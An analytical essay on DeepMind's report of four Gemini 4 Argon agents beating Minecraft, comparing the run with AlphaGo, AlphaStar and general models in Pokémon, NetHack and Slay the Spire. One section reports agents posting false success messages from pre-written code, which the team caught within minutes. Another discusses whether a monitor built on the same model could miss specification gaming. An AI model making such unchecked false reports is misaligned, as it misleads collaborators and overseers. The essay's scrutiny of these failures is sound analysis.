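The first player entered the End 13 hours and 33 minutes into the run, and the dragon died 13 hours and 41 minutes later. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes this as about half the run spent fighting the dragon. For roughly the first seven and a half hours, the team attacked a dragon that kept returning to full health. They spent most of the remaining time on the crystals. The final fight, after the last crystal was gone, took only 39 minutes.

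The dragon killed the players 69 times. Between attempts, the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game, including the number of its current behaviour phase. They also wrote rules for each other, such as never to wait on the platform where players arrive and to approach the dragon only while it perched.

Sometimes the dragon got stuck, and the agents found that they could reset it by leaving the End, which the game unloads when nobody is there. The quickest way out was to jump into the void around the island, because a player who dies returns to their bed in the Overworld. Human players use this shortcut too. About 17 and a half hours into the run, all four agents jumped within six minutes of each other, so some of the deaths in this run were deliberate.

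The dragon has 200 health points, according to DigMinecraft's *Ender Dragon in Minecraft*. About 21 hours in, auratian told the team that the dragon kept returning to full health because of the crystals. auratian also worked out that a player could stack dirt to climb up beside a pillar, punch the crystal, and dig back down by hand.

Human players usually do this differently. The Minecraft Wiki recommends a bow as the main weapon, partly for destroying the crystals, and a sword for when the dragon is perching and arrows cannot hurt it. The agents' method was slow, but it needed only dirt, which made it practical for agents that kept dying and losing their equipment.

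The team destroyed the ten crystals over the next four hours and 40 minutes. gyldenia destroyed six of them, and bulicame struck the final blow against the dragon with 2.5 of its own 20 health points left.

Faldor and colleagues do not explain why the crystals took so long. The model had almost certainly seen in its training data that the crystals heal the dragon, as nearly any guide to the fight mentions it. The rules they quote from before the breakthrough are about surviving near the dragon, getting close to it and resetting it. This suggests that the agents thought they were not landing enough hits, and did not ask why the damage didn't last. auratian's remark that nobody needed a pickaxe also suggests that the team may have thought the crystals were out of reach. Either way, knowing that the crystals heal the dragon was not enough to make the agents act on it when they needed to.

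### How the agents learned without new weights

Argon's weights did not change during the run. Anything that the agents learned had to be in their context, their notes or their code.

Programs could store values and functions for later programs to use. By the end, the agents had 146 of these stored, including 42 helper functions. Some helper functions counted items or made a player walk for a set time. One ran in the background and kept a player afloat in water, so that it wouldn't sink while its agent was thinking, which could take a minute.

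The most widely used tool solved a problem with the harness. When a program reached its time limit, parts of it could keep running after the agent had moved on, so that two programs would be steering the same player. The agents dealt with this by giving each program a number. A simplified, invented version would look like this:

```
global.latest = (global.latest || 0) + 1;
const mine = global.latest;
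const isCancelled = () => global.latest !== mine;

while (!isCancelled()) {
  await mineNextBlock(bot);
}
```

Suppose this is program 50. Until the agent starts program 51, `latest` and `mine` are both 50, so the loop continues. Then `latest` becomes 51, and if program 50 is still running, it stops on its next pass through the loop because the numbers differ. The agents' own counter appears in 1,519 programs, more than half of the total.

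The agents shared other lessons as notes. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia told the others about a quirk in how Mineflayer crafts items and gave them a workaround. All four agents adopted it, and 655 of their programs contain a helper function for it. The team also shared the coordinates of chests, portals and dangers, so they could avoid repeating each other's exploration.

DeepMind asked the agents only for reusable tools and written lessons, and let them decide what to build and what to record. Voyager's researchers, by contrast, designed its skill library themselves.

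The notes did not always prevent further trouble. The team wrote rules for the End within a few hours of arriving but still needed many more hours to win. DeepMind describes only one run, which used shared notes, so nobody can tell how much time the notes saved.

Some of the messages were false. A program written by auratian announced a success that had not happened. auratian retracted it two minutes later, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". auratian had written the announcement in advance, and the program posted it without checking whether the plan had worked. One second after burning to death, janesick reported coming back with twelve portions of blaze powder. gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. janesick's message may also have been written in advance, since one second is hardly enough time for an agent to read about its death and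 write a false report.

Mistakes of this kind are a particular risk for agents that act through code, because a program can post a message that states something as fact when the agent has not yet seen it. The agents caught both errors within minutes, but in a long task, an unnoticed false report could send the whole team in the wrong direction.

Faldor and colleagues group specialisation, shared notes, tool-building, rescues and corrections under the heading "Emergent Behaviors". The label fits specialisation and rescues best, because the instructions mentioned neither, apart from the line about sharing the work. The instructions did ask for tools, notes and honest corrections in general terms, so the label fits those less well, though the agents worked out for themselves which ones this game required.

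### Programs, deaths and cost

The agents did similar amounts of work, though gyldenia wrote the most in the chat:

| Agent | Programs | Messages | Main contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| janesick | 646 | 50 | Tools, the Nether fortress, locating the stronghold |
| gyldenia | 727 | 79 | Food and supplies, six of the ten crystals |
| auratian | 735 | 53 | Lighting the Nether portal, the way up to the crystals |
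| bulicame | 675 | 47 | Enderman shelters, the final blow |

Together, the four agents wrote 2,783 programs and 229 messages before the win. About 22% of the programs, or roughly 600, ended in an error. Some of these may have been correct, because the pathfinding plugin also returns an error when it fails to reach its goal, for example because a route is blocked.

The players died 605 times, mostly to monsters. On average, that was one death every 2.7 minutes across the team, or about one every 11 minutes per player. Few people would keep playing if they died this often, but a player who dies in survival mode loses only time and equipment, so the agents could keep trying.

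The game server also failed and restarted six times, which paused the world for about 20 minutes in total. The server saved the world every five minutes and restarted from the latest save, so a restart could undo a few minutes of progress or setbacks.

For comparison, Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours for people to finish Minecraft's main story, from the website HowLongToBeat, and a speedrun record of under seven minutes in a random world. Neither figure is closely comparable, because the team's 27 hours add up to about 109 hours of play across four players, who used programs instead of a screen and keyboard.

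The four players made about 24,000 calls to the model, or between eight and nine for each program. The model processed about 1.35 billion input *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models work with. The number is so large because an agent sends its context again with every call, about 56,000 tokens on average. The system could reuse work from earlier calls for 91% of the input, which made that part much cheaper. The model generated only about 16 million tokens of output, 4 million of them while thinking.

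At Argon's introductory list price, this comes to about \$520 up to the win, or \$19 an hour for the whole team. At the standard price, it comes to \$1,040. The full session, which included the Observer and another day of activity after the dragon's death, comes to about \$810 at the introductory price or \$1,620 at the standard price. These are estimates of what a customer would pay for the model. They do not show what Google spent to run it, and they leave out the cost of the cloud machines.

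### How DeepMind checked the win

Minecraft gives a player the "Free the End" advancement for killing the dragon, and the server log shows that bulicame received it 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program. DeepMind recorded every program with its output, all of the chat and the full server log. No program used a server command, which rules out the easiest way to cheat.

It is harder to establish that the agents did nothing else improper along the way. The Observer, which covered the whole session and had instructions to check claims against the record, reported no specification gaming. DeepMind researchers also found none, but they read only a sample of the logs. Faldor and colleagues call the Observer an independent witness, and it was independent in that it took no part in the game. But it ran on the same model as the players, so it might have missed the same things or accepted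 the same excuses.

People could also disagree about what counts as an exploit. The agents read the dragon's behaviour phase from the game's data and emptied the End to reset it. Both are possible with the standard library in an ordinary survival game, and the objective permitted any means within the rules of survival mode. A stricter judge might still object to reading the phase, because a person playing normally never sees that number.

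The agents had web search throughout, so they could have looked up a guide to the game. Faldor and colleagues give only indirect evidence that they did not. None of the 2,839 programs that the players ran in the session made a network request or referred to a web source, and neither the chat nor the Observer's report mentions one. But the search tool was on the agents' own machines, separate from the programs that ran in the game, so an agent could have read a web page and written its next program without leaving any trace in those records. The logs of the agents' own tools would show whether this happened, but the evidence in the paper does not cover them.

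The long delay over the crystals is only weak evidence that nobody looked up the dragon fight. Even a brief guide would have mentioned the crystals, but the agents were also slow to use what the model had already learned about them in training, and they might have been just as slow to use a web page.

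## The three systems on the same measures

AlphaGo, AlphaStar and the Argon team were tested too differently for a single score to rank them. The table compares the test conditions and results. The AlphaGo column covers the versions that played Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and the AlphaStar column covers the final version from 2019.

| Measure | AlphaGo | AlphaStar | Argon team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of skill | 160,000 human games, then more than 30 million games of self-play | 971,000 human replays, then 44 days of league play | General training data, including a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer |
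| Interface | The whole board, one move per turn | A list of units, at most 22 actions in five seconds | Text with exact coordinates, and programs that control a player |
| Standard of success | Beating professionals | Rating among human players | Killing the dragon, with no opponent |
| Result | 5–0 against Fan, 4–1 against Lee | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Dragon dead after 27 h 14 min |
| Attempts | 10 formal games | 90 online games | 1 run |
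| Cost | About 34,000 GPU-hours to train two of its networks | About 405,000 TPU-hours of training | About \$520 to run the model, at introductory prices |
| Where it keeps what it learned | Weights | Weights | Notes and code |

### Did Argon win without training on Minecraft?

Some press reports described the win more strongly than DeepMind did. Leong (2026), in *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours*, wrote that the agents won "from scratch without any human assistance or game-specific modifications." The agents did start with empty inventories in a new world. But in machine learning, "from scratch" usually means starting from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did, and Argon started with everything it had learned in training. Nobody helped the agents during the run, though they relied on Mineflayer and its route planner, which volunteers had already written. The claim of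 no game-specific modifications is the best supported, because DeepMind reports no change to the model for Minecraft.

Faldor and colleagues contrast the agents with systems that learned from recorded or actual play, but do not say which games, if any, Argon practised during its training. Developers usually train a model on text first and then let it practise tasks for rewards, and a game could be one of those tasks. Google's (2026) summary of the training data for an earlier family of models, Gemini 3 Pro, uses broad categories such as web documents, code, video and reinforcement learning data. These could include thousands of hours of Minecraft or none. DeepMind does have recordings of people playing games, since it trained SIMA 2 on them, but it left Minecraft out of that training.

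The agents' mistakes are decent evidence that the model had not practised Minecraft through Mineflayer at length, though they can't rule out a little practice. They look like the mistakes of a player who has read a lot about the game but hardly played it. A model with long practice would probably have known about the quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, which gyldenia had to discover in the first 19 minutes. It would also be unlikely to spend seven hours attacking a dragon that kept healing.

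Reading about a game and practising it teach different things. A Minecraft guide explains that blazes live in Nether fortresses and drop rods. Practice teaches how many hits from a blaze a player can take, and how often stepping back from a fireball lands the player in lava. It also teaches things that nobody has written down, because players experience the consequences of their actions whether or not anyone understands them.

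How much a model can learn from text therefore depends on the game. People can write down every step of the route to the Ender Dragon, and many have, so Minecraft was a favourable choice for a model trained on a lot of text. Strong Go players have also written plenty of books, but AlphaGo still had to learn to judge positions from millions of examples.

The systems had very different amounts of practice. AlphaStar's 971,000 replays, at about ten minutes each, come to roughly 160,000 hours, or 18 years of continuous play, before its league started. The Argon team had the 109 player-hours of the run itself, and DeepMind reports no earlier practice. The phrase "without game-specific training" therefore fits what DeepMind reports about Argon's practice, but not what it reports about Argon's reading.

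DeepMind could test how much the reading mattered by changing some of the recipes, or having different creatures drop the rods and pearls, so that every guide in the training data would be wrong on those points. If the agents then took much longer, or never finished, that would mean the original win was mostly due to the guides. Faldor and colleagues did not try this experiment.

### How much the interfaces helped

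DeepMind measured how much some parts of the interface helped AlphaGo and AlphaStar. AlphaGo's hand-designed features improved its prediction of human moves by only 1.3 percentage points. Vinyals and colleagues varied AlphaStar's limit on actions in their shorter training runs. With a tenth of the normal allowance, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 1,145. That was still well above the 936 of an agent that had only imitated people, so AlphaStar's skill in these tests did not depend mainly on acting quickly.

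There is no such measurement for the Argon team. DeepMind could have hidden from the agents any blocks that were behind solid rock, or removed the route planner, and compared the times. Without that comparison, the best available evidence is where the agents spent their time.

Knowing the position of every nearby block must have helped most at the beginning. A person looking for diamonds digs long tunnels without knowing where the ore is, while a program can use Mineflayer to find the nearest diamond ore and walk to it. The team had diamonds within two hours. But it spent about 70% of the run getting from blaze rods to Eyes of Ender and then destroying the crystals in the End, where the main difficulty was monsters that moved and attacked in real time.

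The interface was partly a handicap in those fights, because the game kept running while the agents were thinking, and an agent could not change its actions partway through a program. A person fighting a blaze can see a fireball coming and react. Compared with a person's play, the interface probably made the early game much faster and the fights slower and deadlier.

The systems also made decisions at very different speeds. In a typical Go game of 150 moves, AlphaGo chose 75. AlphaStar looked at the game about every 370 milliseconds, so it made roughly 1,600 decisions in ten minutes. Each Argon player ran about 700 programs in 27 hours, or about one every two and a half minutes. A program could contain hundreds of small actions, which the agent planned in advance and the code carried out. AlphaStar's rating therefore reflects both its decisions and how well it carried them out from moment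 to moment, while the Argon result is much stronger evidence of planning and programming ability than of reflexes.

An unfair interface also matters less in Minecraft than in StarCraft II. MaNa lost games because AlphaStar fought faster than he could, but janesick put no one at a disadvantage by looking up a block behind a wall. The interface is a problem only when people compare the team's time with a human player's.

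### Beating champions and finishing a game

Joseph Suarez, a reinforcement learning researcher, objected in an online post to the excitement about the run, saying that ten-year-olds do this in an afternoon.

AlphaGo and AlphaStar reached a higher level of play, compared with human players, than Gemini 4 Argon did. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. No more than about 180 of Europe's 90,000 ranked StarCraft II players were rated above AlphaStar. Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft, which many children have also done.

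The figure of an afternoon is harder to check. Faldor and colleagues cite a median human time of 45 hours and a record of under seven minutes, and an afternoon is far from both.

The 45-hour figure is a median from HowLongToBeat, a website where people report their own playing times. Those times include hours spent building and exploring, so a player who does that for 40 hours before looking for a fortress can still be recorded as taking 45 hours to finish. The median also leaves out everyone who never finished. It is therefore a poor guide to how long the game takes a person who goes after the dragon from the start, as the agents did.

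The record comes from a player who has practised the same route many times. Suarez's ten-year-old has presumably played for months and watched videos of the dragon fight before finishing a new world in an afternoon. A child who had never played would probably need much longer. The afternoon doesn't include the child's earlier practice, much as the 27 hours don't include Argon's training.

Whether the agents were faster or slower than people also depends on how the team's time is counted, and there are three defensible ways to count it. The team was faster than the human median in elapsed time, but its 109 player-hours are more than twice the median. Counting only the 40% of those hours when a program was running gives about 44 hours, almost exactly the median.

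The speedrun record is more informative in one respect, because it shows how much faster the game can be finished. The Argon team took at least 230 times as long as the record holder. Nobody had asked the agents to hurry, and killing the dragon was their only criterion, so some of that gap may reflect the instructions. But finishing times still provide something like a ranking, even though Minecraft has no opponent, and DeepMind could use them in later tests.

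In Go, a handicap shows how large the difference between two players is, and Minecraft's difficulty settings could serve the same purpose. Silver and colleagues gave other programs four free moves at the start, and AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Minecraft has Easy, Normal and Hard settings, and DeepMind reports a run only on Easy. AlphaStar, by contrast, played the full game of StarCraft II against people who were trying to beat it.

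Suarez's objection works well against the idea that the run showed superhuman play, but DeepMind does not claim that. DeepMind claims that a coding agent pursued one goal for more than a day in a game it wasn't built for, and the objection is weaker against that claim. Ten-year-olds aren't specialized for Minecraft either, and they play from the screen with their own hands, so the comparison shows how far the agents still are from playing the way people do.

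### One success in one attempt

Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, which they say cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds.

Suppose that every run has the same chance $p$ of success, whatever happened in the others. The chance that $n$ runs out of $n$ succeed is then $p^n$. A common way to set a lower limit on $p$ is to find the value at which the observed result would have had only a 5% chance:

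$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For one success in one attempt, $n = 1$ and the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 5%. At this confidence level, the run is compatible with a team that fails 19 times out of 20.

AlphaGo's five formal wins against Fan Hui give a bound of $0.05^{1/5}$, or about 55%. The match against Lee Sedol included a loss, so the calculation has to include both ways of winning at least four games out of five:

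$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.05$$

This gives $p \approx 0.34$. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least this good for AlphaGo in about 19% of matches. The match was therefore weak statistical evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player. Most of the evidence comes from other results, mainly the later wins by improved versions over the world's top-ranked player. Against other programs, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games, which puts the bound at 99%.

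AlphaStar's final agents won 61 of their 90 games on Battle.net, which gives a lower bound of 59% on their win rate. DeepMind's online test covered 360 games in total, including those played by two earlier versions. The matchmaking system tries to pair players of similar strength, so even a very strong player may win only a little more than half of its games. AlphaStar's rating is therefore a better measure of its level, and the number of games matters mainly for judging how uncertain that rating is.

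AlphaGo's bounds are on its chance of beating a particular opponent, while the Argon team's is on its chance of finishing at all. Still, the Argon team had far fewer opportunities to fail.

The 5% is a floor and a poor best guess. If someone had considered every value of $p$ equally likely before the run, the average after one success would be

$$\frac{1+1}{1+2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

and the corresponding lower limit would be about 22%. Other starting assumptions give other answers, since one observation has little power to override them.

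Faldor and colleagues say the winning run was "the first launch we tried", which is some evidence of reliability. If DeepMind had launched twenty runs and described only the one that worked, the result would be almost no evidence of it. The four players shared a world, a chest and a set of notes, so they shouldn't be counted as four separate successes.

The run gives mixed evidence about how reliably the team would win. The team recovered from 605 deaths and six server restarts, so a typical accident was clearly not enough to stop it. The players could also keep returning to the fight, and Faldor and colleagues mention no deadline, so a team that never reached a dead end might eventually win almost every time. But the agents came within two and a half minutes of losing all twelve Eyes of Ender. They also had a favorable world, with a village that had plenty of lava for the portal. GPT-6 Astra,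 playing alone, did not finish in 141 hours. The chance of winning within, say, 48 hours in a random world would be a more useful measure than the chance of ever winning.

Anyone with access to Argon could estimate its win rate by repeating the run. Ten wins in ten runs would raise the lower bound to 74%, and 29 wins in 29 runs would raise it to 90%. At Argon's standard price, 29 runs as long as the first would cost about \$30,000, and they could all happen at the same time.

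### What \$520 paid for

AlphaStar's training used 12 agents with 32 chips each for 44 days:

$$12 \times 32 \times 44 \times 24 = 405{,}504 \text{ TPU-hours}$$

AlphaGo's imitation network trained for three weeks and its value network for one week, each on 50 GPUs, for a total of 33,600 GPU-hours. That total leaves out the self-play, including the 30 million games that supplied the value network's training data. A GPU from 2015 and a TPU from 2019 are also very different chips, so the two totals give only a rough idea of scale.

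The Argon team's \$520 is a different kind of number, the price a customer would have paid to use a finished model. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) gives the introductory prices as \$2 per million tokens of input and \$10 per million of output, with 95% off for input that the system can reuse from earlier calls. The players' 1.35 billion input tokens included about 1,228 million reused ones and 122 million new ones, and the agents generated 16 million tokens of output. In dollars, that makes

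$$122 \times 2 + 1{,}228 \times 0.10 + 16 \times 10 \approx 244 + 123 + 160 = 527$$

which matches DeepMind's figure apart from rounding. Without the discount for reused input, the run would have cost about \$2,860. The introductory prices were due to double after 30 November 2026.

If a TPU-hour cost \$2, an assumed round figure, AlphaStar's training would have cost about \$810,000, enough for nearly 800 Minecraft runs at Argon's standard price. AlphaStar's total covers learning the game, while the \$520 covers playing Minecraft once with a model that had already learned most of what it needed, so the comparison doesn't show that playing games has become 800 times cheaper.

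The \$520 is more comparable to the cost of running AlphaStar after its training. AlphaStar's 90 final games took roughly 15 hours at about ten minutes each, and a finished agent can play on one good consumer graphics card. That computing would cost a few dollars at most, so the general model is far more expensive to run.

Argon's training must have cost far more than AlphaStar's, though DeepMind gives no figure in the Minecraft paper. Minecraft's share of that cost depends on how it is divided among the model's uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cost \$1 billion and that customers use the model for a million times as much work as this run required. Dividing the training cost equally across each unit of work would add \$1,000 to the cost of the run. If Minecraft were the model's only use, the full \$1 billion would count toward the run. All of AlphaStar's training cost counts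 toward StarCraft II, because its agents can do nothing else.

Google presumably wants its customers to pay for Argon's training eventually, so the list price may already include some of that cost, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

A general model saves the cost of a training run for each new game. But a laboratory that wants to use a player for one game millions of times would do well to train a small network once, since it costs almost nothing to run.

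### Learning in weights and learning in notes

AlphaGo and AlphaStar needed millions of games to adjust their weights, while the Argon agents could learn from a single event. After one Ghast fireball destroyed a pile of items, the team had a rule and an explanation within minutes.

Drawing a conclusion from one event also makes it easy to learn the wrong thing, because the agent has no other cases to check it against. If the agent records the mistake in shared memory, the other three can adopt it too. Even accurate notes may miss the main problem, as the agents' rules for the End did while the crystals kept healing the dragon.

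Notes also suit some skills better than others. An agent can write a rule such as "Approach the dragon only while it perches" in one line, and a calculation such as finding where two lines cross in a short program. A strong Go player's judgement of a position fits in neither, so AlphaGo had to store it in weights. An agent could write a program that trains a network for such a skill, which would be game-specific training done by the agent itself, but the Argon agents did not need to do this in Minecraft.

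AlphaStar's weights store what the agent learned. A new Argon agent would start with nothing learned from the winning run unless DeepMind gave it the notes and code. Voyager's saved programs helped it in a second world, so the Argon team's records would probably help a second team too, especially with the crystals. Faldor and colleagues report no such test. It would be useful because the difference between the two teams' times would show how much of the learning the records had captured.

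Such a test would also show a limit of the usual definition of "game-specific training", which counts only changes to the weights. The second team would start with notes from 109 player-hours of Minecraft, and after ten more runs it might have a thorough manual and a large library of tested programs. By that definition, it would still have had no training on the game. A fair description would have to mention the inherited notes, just as a description of AlphaStar has to mention the replays.

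People can see what a system has learned more easily when it is stored in notes and code than in network weights. A programmer can open the helper function that works around Mineflayer's crafting quirk, see what it does and fix it if it is wrong. Nobody can read and correct AlphaStar's 139 million weights in this way. KataGo turned out to misjudge large rings of stones. A person can describe that weakness in a sentence, but its developers had to train it further because there was no line of code to correct.

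## 2025 to December 2026: general models in other games

Gemini 4 Argon was a strong model when it finished Minecraft, but not the strongest available. In *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 on the group's index of general capabilities, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and a little behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. If general ability explains Argon's win, similar models should also do well in other long games, and mostly they do. But where someone has trained a very good specialised system for the same game, that system still wins far more often.

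### Pokémon and its harnesses

In February 2025 Anthropic began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 role-playing game that many children finish. Claude got lost in caves for days and did not come close to finishing. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical *Pokémon Blue* on a stream run by Joel Zhang, an independent developer.

The two runs don't show whether Gemini was the better player, because the models had different harnesses, and Zhang himself warned people not to compare them. Zhang's harness kept a map of the areas Gemini had explored and marked the squares it could walk on. Gemini could also call on extra copies of itself with special instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. The harness helped most with navigation, which was Claude's main difficulty.

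Finishing Pokémon doesn't take a large model. Pitkin, a programmer who blogs about reinforcement learning, was struck that a policy with fewer than 10 million weights could do it after training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method). Gemini's Pokémon win was interesting because Gemini is a general model, so how much of the work Zhang had done mattered a great deal.

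### Two ways to win NetHack

NetHack is an old dungeon game drawn in text characters. To win, which players call ascending, the player has to go down more than 50 levels, take an amulet from the bottom, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god. The first death ends the game, whereas the Argon team's players died 605 times in Minecraft.

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on 21 September 2026. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) believes this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server and won in 37,140 game turns on its third attempt. It had come close on its first.

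In January, Kenny thought a language model would need a meticulously handmade harness to win, and built one. For the winning run, Kenny wrote no code and did not read the code that Astra wrote. Astra made its own helper programs for the tedious parts of the game and kept its memory in files, much as Argon's agents did a few weeks later. The run is a good answer to the complaint about the Pokémon harnesses.

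Astra's NetHack win does not control for prior knowledge, because Astra could consult reference material, including the game's source code, which contains every rule. This is less unfair than it sounds, since devoted human players read the source code too. But the win does not show how well Astra would play without that information.

One win in three attempts also leaves the success rate very uncertain. If every attempt had the same chance $p$, the chance of at least one win in three would be $1-(1-p)^3$. This equals 5% at $p \approx 0.017$, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is about 1.7%. Other general models have done much worse than Astra. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a game by how often people who got equally far went on to win. Its agents, which ran on models older than Astra, scored at most 25.7% when they played a dungeon once. The best score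 rose to 40.8% when an agent could play the same dungeon five times in a row and search a log of its earlier games.

In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) regard all the earlier wins, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company, Antithesis, sells a software-testing system. They report that the system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, with a median time of under two minutes on the seeds it solves.

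That success rate is far higher than anything Astra has shown, but it measures a search that can undo its mistakes, whereas Astra had one life per attempt and could not take anything back. Antithesis runs a program so that the same inputs always produce the same result. Its search can therefore return to an earlier moment, try something different, and keep whatever works, until it has a list of inputs that wins on that particular seed.

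A small invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a game contains 20 dangers, and a player survives each with a probability of 80%. Someone with one life gets through all of them with a probability of

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

or about once in 87 games. A search that can return to the moment before each danger needs $1/0.8 = 1.25$ tries per danger on average, or about 25 in all, and almost always gets through. The player hasn't become any better at the game.

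Antithesis's 80% is not equivalent to a NetHack player's win rate. A person or an AI agent guides the system's search by describing part of what to do, and the search fills in the rest. Such a search is useful for testing because a tester wants to find the one rare path that leads to a bug.

### Slay the Spire: general and specialised systems on the same game

*Slay the Spire* comes closest to a direct comparison. It is a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower through a series of turn-based fights. The deck starts weak, and the player chooses new cards after most fights. The cards on offer, the enemies and the order of the draw pile depend on chance, and death ends the run. The original game's highest difficulty level is Ascension 20, and players who want the hardest version must also defeat an extra final boss, the Heart.

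In Epoch AI's benchmark SpireClimb, general models play Slay the Spire by looking at the screen and clicking. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that the leading models could barely beat the game some months earlier and now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs at the base difficulty but only 17% at the hardest. GPT-6.1 Sol did best at the hardest difficulty, with 20%, and the other models won almost no runs there.

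The specialised system is a hobby project. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that learned *Slay the Spire* with AlphaZero's method, starting with almost no knowledge of how the game works. The game has no opponent, so this was not self-play in the usual sense. The program played 13.8 million games in about a month on one desktop computer. At an hour per game, a person would need more than 1,500 years to play that many. After this training, the program won 90 of 100 test games at Ascension 20 with the Heart.

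SpireClimb's hardest setting also combines Ascension 20 with the Heart, so the difficulty matches. Other conditions differ:

- Amber Eye plays only one character, the Ironclad. Characters can matter a lot, especially to weaker players.
- It receives the state of the game as data through a mod, whereas the general models have to read the screen.
- It examines about 262,000 positions before each move. It can do this because its developer wrote a fast simulator of the game.

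Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty by clicking on the screen, so clicking can't be the main obstacle for the general models. The lack of a simulator seems more important. A general model in SpireClimb has to work out what its cards will do by reasoning alone, while Amber Eye can try thousands of lines of play. Amber Eye does not know the seed either, so its advantage does not come from knowing the future. I think the gap between 20% and 90% is too wide to be explained by test conditions alone, but it compares a network plus its search with a model working without either.

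Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at this setting, according to Mantell and Stewart. Amber Eye played only 100 test games, so its true win rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. It therefore plays the Ironclad roughly as well as the best people play the game.

The sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, came out in March 2026 and gives a second comparison. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, trained a separate network for each of six characters. Most of these learned from 1.3 to 2.1 billion decisions, and the first took 6.7 billion. The table shows the results at the sequel's highest difficulty alongside those for the original:

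| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | – |
| Amber Eye (Ironclad only) | 90% | – |
| AlphaDefect, with search | – | 68–80%, depending on the character |
| Top human players (estimates) | 85% | 95% |

AlphaDefect also played the released game on a public livestream and won 645 of 866 runs, almost exactly as many as expected from its earlier tests. It won about twice as often as Astra, though the two figures are not perfectly comparable because Astra played an older version of the sequel.

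Astra, a general model with no special training, reached 35% in Slay the Spire 2, far more than systems trained for the game. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026) describes networks that averaged 8.2% across five characters. A rival system with tree search reached 8.8% on the same games. Astra played the same version of the game as those networks.

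Those networks had about as much training as most of AlphaDefect's, so the difference probably lies in the design. Chen and colleagues show that performance depended heavily on the network's inputs. The game engine calculates facts such as each card's damage after all modifiers and passes them to the network. When the researchers removed these calculations partway through one character's training and let it continue, the network's win rate ended up 8.3 points below that of an unchanged copy. When they removed the labels that identify each card and enemy, the network won no runs. People had to make many such design choices before AlphaDefect could outplay Astra, which needed only a screen and a mouse.

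#### Did the models already know the game?

The original *Slay the Spire* is nearly a decade old, and people have written a great deal about it. Epoch AI tested the models on the sequel partly because the models had less information about it. Astra did better in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is also easier than the original's.

The human win rates allow a rough correction for the difference in difficulty. Top players win 85% of the time in the original and 95% in the newer game, so their odds of winning rise from 5.7 to 19, a factor of about 3.4. Astra's odds in the original are $0.17/0.83 \approx 0.20$. Multiplying them by the same factor gives about 0.69, or a win rate of 41%, compared with Astra's actual 35%. This assumes that the change in difficulty affects Astra as it does top players, which may well be wrong. Still, the small gap suggests that Astra lost little by knowing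 less about the newer game, which fits Mantell and Stewart's view that the scores on the original do not come only from prior knowledge.

#### Where the runs go wrong

Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, a Japanese news article, covers a paper that tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.1 and other models on Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty. The models struggled in the second half of a run because they had played too safely. This mistake is easy to make, Chen and colleagues explain, because cards that help a player survive the early fights often make a poor deck for the last bosses, which have so much health that the deck's damage has to keep growing during the fight. A player who always takes the safest card can seem to be doing well for two acts and then be unable to win.

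AlphaDefect also loses late, with the last two bosses accounting for 47% to 68% of its losses, depending on the character. To find out whether bad decks or bad play were to blame, the researchers took 241 lost runs by one character, went back to just before those bosses, and redrew the random events. The network won both fights from 41% of these positions, while a solver that knew in advance which cards would come up won from 79%. The gap gives some idea of how much foreknowledge helps and why Antithesis's NetHack results need a separate category, though part of it comes from the solver's search.

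#### Specialised training has become cheap

AlphaStar's league used 384 TPU chips for 44 days. Amber Eye used a desktop computer for a month, and the six AlphaDefect networks took 25 days of training in total, mostly with one consumer graphics card at a time. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, at a level far above the best humans. It cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier efforts costing millions had failed.

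A specialised system is therefore a realistic option for anyone with a fast simulator and some expertise. It can also handle some changes to the game. After the researchers added the new cards to its vocabulary, AlphaDefect's network for one character won 76.9% of runs on a newer version of the sequel that it had never trained on, compared with 76.7% on the old one. But when the developer released a new character, the researchers had to train a separate network for it, which took three and a half days. A general model could have played the new character immediately, though perhaps not well.

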